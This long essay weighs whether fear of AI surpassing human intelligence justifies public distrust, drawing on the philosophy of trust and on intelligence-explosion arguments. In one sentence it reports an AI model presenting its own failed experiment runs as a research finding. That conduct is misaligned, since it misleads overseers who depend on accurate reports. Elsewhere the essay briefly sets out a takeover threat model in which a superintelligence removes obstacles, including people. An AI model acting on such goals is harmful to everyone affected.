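# Whether fear of AI surpassing human intelligence justifies public distrust of AI

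## The question and the argument behind it

Many people distrust artificial intelligence (AI) partly because they expect it to become more intelligent than humans and escape human control. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether that expectation is realistic. Even if it is, fear of future machines may not be a good reason to distrust today's machines, companies and public bodies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University national poll of American adults, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Both views are common, but that does not mean the concern justifies the distrust.

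Too much or too little public distrust of AI can lead to bad regulation. The British magazine New Humanist, in its Winter 2025 edition, warned that dread of superintelligent machines could push legislators into hasty laws that outlast the panic. It also warned that industry lobbying could leave a plausible threat without adequate rules. Such lobbying is more likely to succeed when the public distrusts AI too little.

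### What it means to surpass human intelligence

Any claim that machines have surpassed people leaves two things to fill in: which tasks, and which people.

The weakest version concerns a single task, and by that standard machines overtook people decades ago. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, a Google program, later reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Neither program could translate a sentence or read a contract. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the subject, allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences of this kind. *AI as IA* (2025) cites both programs as examples and describes Deep Blue as the narrower of the two.

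A much stronger claim is that one system does as well as people at most kinds of intellectual work. Researchers call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they disagree about how capable it must be to qualify. Morris and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that ranks systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as half of them, an "expert" system at least as well as 90 percent, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale also classes systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that generality comes in degrees and divided it into five levels by how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered.

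Other definitions set different thresholds. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already exceed people at many things, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at a good number of tasks by the time it becomes adequate at the rest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) requires AGI to match most human experts, but only on intellectual tasks that someone can do at a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. The same system could therefore count as AGI under one definition but not the other.

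Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom defines it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", and he leaves open how it would work and whether it would be conscious. Genewein and colleagues compare it with organisations instead of individuals. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need a tenth of the time or less. They specify the date because people can do more with better tools, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. Given long enough, the experts could even build a superintelligence and hand the problem to it.

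Genewein and colleagues stress that even a machine that met this standard would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physical law and the mathematics of computation limit what any machine can do. They borrow a measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores an agent by its average performance over every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. This score has no natural threshold between AGI and superintelligence.

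Public discussion tends to blur these distinctions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that even the specialist literature often uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. A reader who learns that a company expects AGI within a few years may conclude that it expects machines that outthink whole research institutes by then, which is a different and much larger forecast.

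### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading models now outdo specialists in some fields, most clearly mathematics, but fall short of ordinary professional standards in others. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) describes the most advanced AI as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

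AI does less well at office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave leading models the jobs its own staff do and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. One of the two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. Newer models still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard. Mollick calls this uneven profile "Jagged AGI". He applies the term to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which built him an accurate website on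 a notoriously hard 1941 literature course but did not notice that its first version was dull.

### Self-improvement, explosion and the loss of primacy

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing part or all of the research that produces its more capable successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use the term loosely. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and the gains shrink with each round. In the strong form, the system also gets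 better at improving itself, which they judge no deployed system has convincingly done. A headline claim that AI now improves itself can therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

An intelligence explosion is very rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Capability that doubles every year becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If it instead doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, the intervals add up to two years, and the number of doublings within those two years has no limit. Mathematicians call the end point of such a curve a singularity. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so on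 the strict definition an "explosion" describes the shape of the growth until something stops it.

Loss of human primacy means that humans are no longer the most capable thinkers, and possibly that they no longer make the decisions. Either can happen without the other. A finance minister may know far less economics than her advisers and still set the budget. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about superintelligence, arguing that even if people could add nothing to its thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. Conversely, a bank can let a crude scoring program decide loan applications even though any of its clerks understands the applicants better. A worry about being outthought therefore needs separate evidence from a worry about being displaced from decisions.

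### The argument from fear to distrust

People who distrust AI because they expect it to surpass them seldom spell out the reasoning. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may come to far surpass human intelligence, perhaps quickly.
2. If it does, humans could lose something of great value.
3. That prospect counts against the trustworthiness of something or someone that companies and governments now ask the public to trust.
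4. The public has good enough grounds for believing this.

Therefore, public distrust of AI is justified.

The opening premise combines a claim about how capable AI may become with a claim about how quickly. Someone could expect superintelligence after a century of gradual progress and reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Speed matters to the rest of the argument because it determines how long people and institutions would have to notice and correct mistakes. The word "may" also matters, because a bare possibility is easy to accept but supports very little without an estimate of how likely it is.

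If AI surpassed human intelligence, people could lose their lives, their control over events, or the sense that their own efforts count. New Humanist traces the gravest of these fears to two ideas. A superintelligent system's goals might diverge from human goals, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, including people. Specialists disagree widely about how likely this is. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rated the danger below that of an asteroid strike, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Accepting that AI could surpass human intelligence is also compatible with great hopes for it. Bostrom, who did much to publicise the risks, told the magazine that superintelligence is "the big unlock" through which any really great future must pass.

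The third premise turns a fear into a reason for distrust. Distrust is a wary or negative attitude towards a party's competence, honesty or goodwill, which is more than a belief that something bad may happen. An asteroid on course for Earth would be terrifying, but it would give nobody a reason to distrust astronomers. Similarly, the prospect of superintelligence is a reason to distrust a company, a regulator or a chatbot only if something connects that party to the prospect. For example, the company might be building superintelligence while hiding what it knows, or the regulator might lack the power to stop it.

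People who fear that AI will surpass human intelligence disagree about whom that fear gives them reason to distrust. In 2016 Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of a philosophy that could end in an AI dictatorship. He now says the world can trust his own company, xAI, to develop superintelligence. New Humanist describes the same pattern among AI leaders more widely, with each confident in his own project and alarmed by his rivals'. Their shared expectation that AI will surpass human intelligence does not settle which of them deserves distrust.

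The last premise concerns people's grounds for their belief, and it could be false even if all the earlier premises were true. A man might believe that AI will overpower humanity because he saw it happen in a film. Even if he turned out to be right, it would be by luck, because the film gave him no evidence about AI. His neighbour, who holds the same belief because several leading computer scientists have publicly explained their reasons for it, has better grounds, even though she could not check any of their work herself. The argument as it stands does not specify how good her grounds have to be.

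The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. The third premise is about "something or someone", so a single untrustworthy company would satisfy it. But "AI" in the conclusion covers the answers a chatbot gives, the firms that build it, the authorities that oversee those firms, and the development of the technology as a whole. Proof that one of these deserves distrust would not show that the other three do.

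An ordinary case shows the ambiguity. A woman who runs a small import business pastes a letter from a Portuguese supplier into a chatbot and relies on the translation to place an order. She also thinks that the company behind the chatbot would hide an alarming test result if publishing it threatened revenue, so she distrusts the company. When a pollster calls, she says that the country should slow the development of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans share this last view, wanting to slow development but not to stop it.

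These attitudes are consistent because each concerns a different thing and rests on different evidence. How often the chatbot mistranslates Portuguese bears on whether she should trust it with her order. What the company has disclosed or concealed bears on her opinion of the company. Her wish for a slower pace depends on where the technology is heading and whether anyone can control it. If she were told that public distrust of AI is justified, she would not know whether to stop using the translator, switch software suppliers, or write to her representative.

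## What distrust is and when it is justified

### Reliance, trust and the state in between

The importer can rely on a chatbot whose maker she distrusts, as she does, because relying on something only means acting as if it will perform as expected, the way commuters rely on bus timetables. Reliance does not even require confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, following the philosopher Richard Holton, explains that a person can plan around something happening while doubting that it will.

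Trust is reliance plus some further attitude, and philosophers disagree about what that attitude is. They usually identify it by how people react when things go wrong. A person is disappointed when her alarm clock fails to ring, but she may feel betrayed when a friend who promised to wake her forgets. Annette Baier, whose 1986 article shaped the modern debate, attributed the difference to goodwill, which we count on from a friend but not from a clock.

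Distrust, similarly, is more than not relying on someone. A manager may leave an overworked colleague off a project without distrusting her. D'Cruz (2020) illustrates the difference in *Trust and Distrust* by pointing out that you owe a colleague an apology if you wrongly distrust her, but not if you merely failed to notice that she is reliably good company.

It is also possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his own colleagues as financial planners, because he has no evidence of how good they are with money. He holds that nobody can both trust and distrust the same person on the same matter. Paul Faulkner, another philosopher, objects that when trust goes, distrust remains. D'Cruz gives a counterexample. Suppose a woman has always kept her word to you, and you then learn that she never had any other option. Her record no longer shows that she is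 trustworthy, but it doesn't show that she is untrustworthy either, so you have reason to go back to being undecided.

Opinion polls can hide this undecided state. Some of the Americans who told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies may have no view of those leaders, rather than distrust them.

Some researchers who study how people use AI think that trust and distrust can coexist. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, draw on psychological research that treats the two as separate dimensions instead of opposite ends of one scale. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, give the example of someone who trusts a system with the tasks its makers trained it for and distrusts it with anything else. D'Cruz only rules out trusting and distrusting on the same matter, so the idea that the two can coexist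 conflicts with D'Cruz's view less than it seems to.

### Hawley's commitment account

The philosopher Katherine Hawley complained that her colleagues treated distrust as an afterthought, and in 2014 she proposed a single account of trust and distrust. On her view, both involve believing that someone has a commitment to do something. We trust them if we also rely on them to meet that commitment, and distrust them if we don't. Neither attitude is appropriate when there is no commitment.

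Two of Hawley's examples show what the commitment adds. She does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them to do it. They never committed to buying any, and if they surprised her with a bottle, she would have no reason to feel remorse for not having relied on them. In the other example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, so you can plan on eating her leftovers. If she eats it all one day, you will go hungry, but she has not betrayed you, because you were only relying on a habit.

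For Hawley, commitments may be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and a person can acquire one simply by taking on a role. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* applies this to medicine. A doctor has no commitment to prescribe opioids, so a patient who wanted them has no grounds for distrust when the doctor suggests another treatment. But the doctor does have a commitment to act in the interests of the patient's health, and a doctor who neglects it becomes untrustworthy.

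People can be untrustworthy without meaning any harm, because the definition does not depend on motives. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley (2015) describes a very nice person who can't refuse a request, takes on too much and misses her deadlines, and another who overrates his skills and later disappoints everyone. By the same reasoning, a company that sincerely promises more safety than it can deliver is untrustworthy in that respect.

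Critics have described cases that Hawley's definition seems to misclassify. D'Cruz imagines that you face a difficult court case and your nephew, a newly qualified lawyer, begs to represent you. You don't doubt his commitment, but you turn him down because he is inexperienced. Hawley's definition classes this as distrust, but D'Cruz thinks it depends on the details. In his view, you do distrust your nephew if you suspect him of using you to launch his practice, or if you think he is neglecting a professional duty to know his own limits. D'Cruz leaves open whether you distrust him if your only concern is his inexperience.

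D'Cruz's other case is a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers have committed to repay, but he does not rely on them to do so. He therefore distrusts them under the definition, even though he would make money if they defaulted. D'Cruz suggests that the definition may be missing defensiveness, since people who distrust someone see that person as a threat.

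Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, gives another counterexample to the definition. A shopper knows that an online retailer has promised to deliver by Christmas and has every reason to think it will. She buys the present from a local shop instead, because it is cheaper and she likes to support local businesses. She believes in the retailer's commitment and does not rely on it, but she does not distrust the retailer. Tallant therefore adds a condition that one distrusts a person only if one declines to rely on her because of reservations about whether she can be relied on. This resolves the shopper's case but not that of the financier, who has such reservations about the borrowers and profits from them.

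A third critic, Andrew Kirton, denies that trusting someone always means relying on them to keep a commitment. He describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save the officers first, though the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats and the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty and felt betrayed when they followed it.

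None of these cases undermines Hawley's main insight, that distrust involves an expectation about what someone *ought* to do as well as a prediction of what they will do. D'Cruz keeps this insight in his own definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He defines distrust as a tendency to avoid relying on people, or being vulnerable to them, where one is entitled to expect something of them. This tendency is based on seeing them as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity.

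### Distrust of the powerful

Krishnamurthy (2015), in *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust*, draws an account of political distrust from Martin Luther King's writings on the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Distrust, in King's sense, is a confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act justly. King distrusted white moderates although he thought they had goodwill and agreed that segregation was wrong. He was confident that fear and a lack of understanding would keep them from doing anything about it.

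King's distrust was also based on evidence. Before the campaign, Birmingham's merchants had promised to take down the humiliating racial signs in their stores, but only a few came down, and those later went back up. Krishnamurthy argues that the resulting distrust led King's supporters to hold sit-ins, boycotts and mass marches, which helped bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She compares distrust to the checks and balances that James Madison wanted in the American constitution, because it protects a minority that the ordinary system has failed.

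Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, agrees with Krishnamurthy that distrust is valuable but doubts that it is only a belief. Someone can believe that an institution is unjust and still rely on it, which may lead to apathy instead of resistance. He prefers Hawley's account, in which distrust includes a decision not to rely on the distrusted party, and suggests adding resentment to it. He also thinks Krishnamurthy understates the value of distrust by considering only its effects. Police brutality also provoked people to political action, but that does not make it a democratic value. For Matthes, a healthy distrust of elected representatives is part of what makes a democracy work, even on occasions when it prevents no abuse.

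D'Cruz objects that distrust often involves no confident prediction. A patient may suspect her doctor of being inattentive, or too fond of gifts from drug companies, without expecting any particular failure. He seems right about ordinary distrust, though Krishnamurthy needs her definition only for political resistance. If he is right, people can be justified in distrusting a company or regulator without predicting that it will betray them.

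However, distrust can be valuable to a democracy without being justified in every case. A habit of questioning officials can be good for a country even though it sometimes leads people to suspect an honest official. Matthes recognises this difficulty, and he prefers Hawley's account partly because it requires that the commitment really exist. White citizens who "distrusted" other whites for failing to favour their own race would not meet this requirement, because nobody had a commitment to do that.

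### Grounds for distrust

The philosopher Trudy Govier listed conditions that warrant distrust, which D'Cruz quotes and considers representative, though perhaps not complete. People warrant distrust if they lie or deliberately deceive, break promises, are hypocrites, try to manipulate others, are corrupt, or cannot be counted on to follow moral norms. They also warrant it if they are incompetent, have no concern for us, or set out to harm us.

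The list contains three kinds of fault:

- **Incompetence** has a single entry, but it probably accounts for most everyday failures, including those of Hawley's overconfident man.
- **Dishonesty** covers lying, hypocrisy, manipulation and corruption. It also covers most broken promises, though some people break promises because they took on more than they could do.
- **Ill will or indifference** covers the wish to harm and the lack of concern.

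Disregard for moral norms can belong with either dishonesty or ill will, depending on which norms a person disregards.

Each fault requires different evidence. Performance tests reveal incompetence. Detecting dishonesty requires comparing what a party said with what it knew at the time. Indifference shows in how people act when caring about others would require a sacrifice. A company might therefore pass every test of its product and still deserve distrust for being dishonest with the public about those tests.

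The three also differ in how they feel and how widely they apply. According to D'Cruz, doubts about competence make people wary or vexed, whereas suspected ill will makes them resentful. Doubts about competence can be limited to one field, so you might distrust someone with your wiring but not with your plumbing. But if you think someone doesn't care whether they harm you, you will distrust them in most of your dealings.

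### Whether anyone can distrust a machine

Most philosophers of trust would say that nobody can, strictly speaking, trust or distrust a machine. Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI* that, on the leading accounts, trusting someone means relying on them and also expecting them to show goodwill, respond to the fact that one is counting on them, or fulfil an obligation. A robot vacuum cleaner cannot have goodwill or commitments, and it makes little sense to feel betrayed by one. People who claim to distrust their vacuum cleaner are therefore either speaking loosely or wrongly attributing a mind to it.

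Other philosophers have developed accounts of trust that include trust in machines. C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it without asking whether it will work. Climbers trust their ropes in this sense, and everyone trusts the ground. On this account, to distrust something is to keep questioning whether it will work. Philip Nickel stays closer to the traditional view. He thinks doctors trust a diagnostic program when they let it decide something important and expect it to do the job it ought to do. If it fails, they blame its designers.

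Nguyen's account and the traditional ones each have trouble with some cases. The citizens of Königsberg supposedly set their day by Immanuel Kant's punctual walks, and Baier used this example to show that people can rely on someone without trusting him. On Nguyen's account, the citizens trusted Kant once they stopped checking whether he would appear, which seems to miss what is special about trust between people. The traditional accounts have no word for the difference between using a navigation app while watching the road signs and following it without thinking.

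Viehoff concludes that neither side wins, provided everyone knows which concept they are using. Many people do not, and critics fear that talk of "trustworthy AI" exploits this confusion and might lead people to credit software with goodwill or overlook the companies responsible when it fails. Viehoff replies that the critics have forgotten about distrust. If people cannot trust a machine, they cannot distrust it either and can only decline to use it. He thinks people need more than that when large companies impose technology on them whose aims may conflict with their own. Being able to regard it with suspicion or even anger may serve them well, whether or not those feelings strictly fit a machine.

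He admits that this depends partly on how people would behave, which is hard to predict. His argument also has a drawback he does not consider. If praise for a machine can distract people from its maker, anger at it can too. For example, a customer who resents a chatbot for a wrong answer may never ask why the company released it.

Both camps can agree that a user may doubt a system's competence and check its output, and that calling this "distrust" is harmless. Suspicions of dishonesty or indifference apply more plausibly to the people who build the system, sell it or decide how to use it.

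Those people mostly act through companies and public bodies, and Hawley doubted that the difference between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, grants that Hawley put the burden of proof on anyone who talks of trusting a group, but replies with an account based on commitments. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) takes a similar approach to politics, on which voters who trust or distrust an official are chiefly judging what commitments the official has and whether he is fulfilling them. Both accounts suggest that distrusting an AI company or its regulator would mean doubting that the organisation will do what it has undertaken to do, or what its role requires.

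### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on making AI trustworthy and too little on when people should distrust it. They use the term "healthy distrust" for a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of an AI system. A program can pass every technical test and still deserve distrust because of who uses it and for what.

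Paaßen and colleagues' main example is a program that estimates a person's risk of future illness. A health insurer uses the scores to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the program, but a customer still distrusts it. They suggest three reasons that might justify her distrust: the insurer makes more money if the scores are too high, even if they aren't; she cannot see how the program arrives at her score; and perhaps no machine should make such important decisions.

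Some of these reasons justify distrust better than others. The insurer's incentive is weak evidence of dishonesty, since many firms could profit by cheating and do not. It justifies the customer in asking for an audit, but not in concluding that the company has overcharged her. Secrecy makes her position worse because it prevents her from finding out whether it has. The last reason is an objection to automated decisions themselves, and would hold even if the insurer were honest and the scores perfect. Someone who accepts it has grounds to oppose such decisions without distrusting anyone.

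Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their own account. Distrust needs another basis, as when an experienced doctor doubts a program's diagnosis because she trusts her own judgement of such cases. People without relevant experience may have no such basis. Others have good reasons for distrust but cannot act on them, because an employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. And if vague unease is enough to justify distrust, institutions could wait indefinitely before adopting something useful. The reply is that past uses of AI for surveillance and discrimination make some delay worthwhile. That may justify caution about new uses in general, but it does not make unease about a particular program evidence against it.

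### Risk, danger and consent

Paaßen and colleagues think it matters that the insurance customer never chose to have a program score her health. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished risk, the possible harm that may follow from one's own decision, from danger, the possible harm that comes from outside, whatever one decides.

The same harm can be a risk for someone who chose to face it and a danger for someone who did not. A sixteenth-century sailor who knew about pirates and chose to cross the Atlantic took the risk of capture. For a slave forced aboard the same ship, the pirates were a danger. Technology can turn a danger into a risk. Once umbrellas are easy to buy, anyone who goes out without one takes the risk of getting wet. Political decisions can also expose other people to danger. A government that runs nuclear power stations takes a risk, but people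 living across the border, who had no say, face a danger.

Most of the public is in the same position with AI as those neighbours are with the power station. Companies decide what to build, employers and agencies decide where to use it, and other people live with the results. Luhmann held that trust applies only to risk. People who face a danger may or may not be confident that all will be well, but they are not trusting anyone, because they have made no decision that could go wrong. Paaßen and colleagues infer that there is no point in asking people to trust AI if others have decided to use it on them. Those people can, as citizens, criticise the institutions that use it.

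Taken strictly, this would seem to prevent such people from distrusting anyone too, which would be odd. A conscript may distrust a commanding officer he did not choose. On Hawley's account, this is because distrust depends on the other party's commitment, and the officer has a commitment to his men whether or not they chose him. People who face AI as a danger can likewise distrust those who made the decisions, if the decision-makers owe them something and there is reason to doubt they will deliver it.

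The importer is in both positions. She took a risk by using a chatbot for her supplier's letter, and she can reduce it by hiring a translator. If superintelligence is coming, it is a danger she faces whether or not she cancels her subscription. Only collective decisions, such as laws on what companies may build, could give her any control over it. Telling her that nobody makes her use AI is therefore a poor answer to her worry about superintelligence.

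### Fear without distrust

To fear something, one only has to think that it may do harm. Hawley described a case, which Tallant reproduces, where fear is reasonable but distrust is misplaced. In a Wild West town, a shaky truce holds, but everyone knows that anything goes in the desert. You meet an armed stranger there. You may try to guess whether he will let you live, and you would be foolish not to be afraid. But he has made no promise, even an implicit one, to spare you. If he shoots, he shows many vices, but untrustworthiness is not one of them. In town, distrust could be appropriate because the truce would commit him to not shooting you.

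Distrust can also occur without fear. An editor may distrust a charming contributor about deadlines without being afraid. But distrust and fear often occur together, and some definitions merge them, which makes them easy to confuse. Paaßen and colleagues cite a well-known definition from organisational psychology, by Roy Lewicki and colleagues, that includes fear of another's conduct as part of distrust.

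Superintelligence does not yet exist and has promised nothing, so on Hawley's account people can fear it but cannot distrust it. They can distrust a company that has promised to build it safely, or a government that has a duty to protect them from it, if they have reason to doubt that the company or government will do so.

### How distrust goes wrong

Distrust that begins with good evidence can go beyond what that evidence supports. The philosopher Karen Jones, whose work D'Cruz reports, describes one way this happens as "spillover", in which distrust loses its focus on the original target and spreads to others nearby. Politicians who want the public to distrust refugees exploit this by dwelling on one shocking crime. With AI, a patient might learn that a chatbot company concealed a fault and then refuse to let a hospital use unrelated software on her X-rays.

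Distrust may reasonably spread to other things affected by the same failing. If you think an electrician who offers to rewire your house does not know how little he knows, you have some reason to doubt him when he offers to fix the plumbing, because the same overconfidence may be at work. Similarly, the reader would have some reason for distrust if the hospital had bought its software from the company that concealed the fault, or had concealed faults itself.

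Distrust also resists evidence. Jones observes that people can sincerely believe someone is trustworthy and still be too anxious to rely on him. Worse, Govier noticed that a distrustful person tends to reinterpret good behaviour as a trick. Suppose a critic dismisses a company's published safety tests as public relations, but would have taken silence as proof that the company was hiding something. His distrust may still happen to be correct, but it no longer depends on what the company does.

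Finally, distrust can help make its targets less trustworthy. Laurence Thomas, a Black American philosopher, wrote in 1990 about white strangers who took him for a threat, and argued that people find it very hard to live morally when others never treat them as decent. D'Cruz adds that someone who can do nothing to earn trust has less incentive to try. This research concerns individuals, and organisations may react differently. But a regulator that everyone assumes is corrupt might well struggle to recruit honest staff.

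Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust both do harm. Peters and Visser call it "overtrust" when people rely on an AI system that is wrong, and "disuse" when they ignore one that is right. General suspicion reduces overtrust but increases disuse. Paaßen and colleagues review psychological research that suggests suspicious people are harder to fool with false information but also more likely to reject true information. Unjustified distrust can also wrong people, since it means thinking badly of them when they have done nothing to deserve it.

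### A test for justified distrust

These accounts differ over what distrust is, but together they suggest what it takes to justify it. Distrust is justified if it meets three conditions:

1. **Target.** It has an identified target, such as a particular system, company, public body or practice.
2. **Evidence.** There is evidence about that target's competence, honesty or goodwill.
3. **Scope.** The distrust extends no further than the evidence does.

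The first condition rules out suspicion of "AI" that has no specific target. Someone may still distrust the development of AI as a whole, but a technology makes no promises, so the distrust has to concern the people and institutions that guide that development.

A person can meet the second condition without proving wrongdoing or even confidently predicting it. A strong incentive to deceive is some evidence, a refusal to allow inspection is stronger evidence, and a broken promise is stronger still. The evidence needed depends on what the person means to do with it. They need hardly any to double-check a translation, which takes a few minutes, but a great deal to accuse a company of fraud.

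The third condition is the easiest to break without noticing. King kept to it when he publicly thanked the white Southerners who had joined the struggle, even though he distrusted white moderates as a group because of what they had repeatedly failed to do. Likewise, if the insurance customer learned that her insurer had ignored warnings about inflated scores, she would have good reason to distrust its premiums and its assurances about them. But she would not yet have reason to distrust a clinic that used the same program, correctly adjusted, to decide which patients to call in first for a check-up.

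## Whether AI will improve itself far beyond human ability

The argument that fear of AI justifies distrusting it starts from the premise that AI may far surpass human intelligence, perhaps quickly. The main reason to expect this to happen quickly is that AI research is intellectual work. If AI becomes good enough at that work, it can help build better AI, which will be even better at building AI.

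### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be a better designer than the people who built it and could design an even better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

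Good's argument assumes a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so it cannot show that anyone will build one. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good also assumed the process repeats, with each machine building a better one. Even repetition does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale, the next is 5 points better than that, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the one before, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

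The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in 2010. His argument needs three premises, in the form in which David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines it:

1. AI systems will become able to design systems more intelligent than themselves.
2. An increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
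3. Each new generation of systems arrives quickly enough.

If all three hold, the gains compound instead of shrinking. Chalmers had in mind a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The third premise matters more than it may seem. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a thousandfold after 73 generations. That would take 73 years at one generation a year, but less than a year and a half at one a week.

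Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing. Chalmers suggested that Turing was only slightly better than the average person at designing machines, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about progress after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably as intelligent as he was but could not have designed a computer, which suggests that the two do not increase together.

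### The growth equation

Economists have a simple way to describe a process that feeds on its own results, and much recent work on self-improving AI uses it:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much a gain in capability speeds up progress. When A doubles, progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5, twice as fast if r is 1, and four times as fast if r is 2.

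Suppose that k is 1 and that A also starts at 1. The equation then gives these levels of capability:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | no finite value |

With r at 0.5, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. With r at 1, it grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. With r at 2, it grows hyperbolically. The curve steepens as it approaches a vertical line at time 1, called an asymptote, and passes every finite level before then. Any r above 1 produces an asymptote at some finite time.

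At time 0.5 the three columns are still close together, so someone with a rough measure of capability could hardly tell which curve AI was on, even though one of them is about to rise sharply. Ord warns that real measurements of AI capability are this rough.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds roughly to r = 1 if generations arrive at a steady rate. Thorstad argues that such growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. Intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty. Most defenders of an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth. They claim that growth could follow a hyperbola over a large range of capability before something stops it. They do not expect capability to become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does.

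### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks a claim this unusual starts out improbable, so its defenders need strong evidence that it will happen, not just that it could.

Rapid growth often stops, as population growth shows. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to the trend implied that it would be infinite by 2026. But the United Nations, in projections that Thorstad cites, expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

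Research slows partly because good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research in the United States yielded more than forty approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the effort needed to keep up that rate grew eighteenfold. AI researchers might be quicker than people and remember more, but Thorstad thinks they would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, no matter who is working on it.

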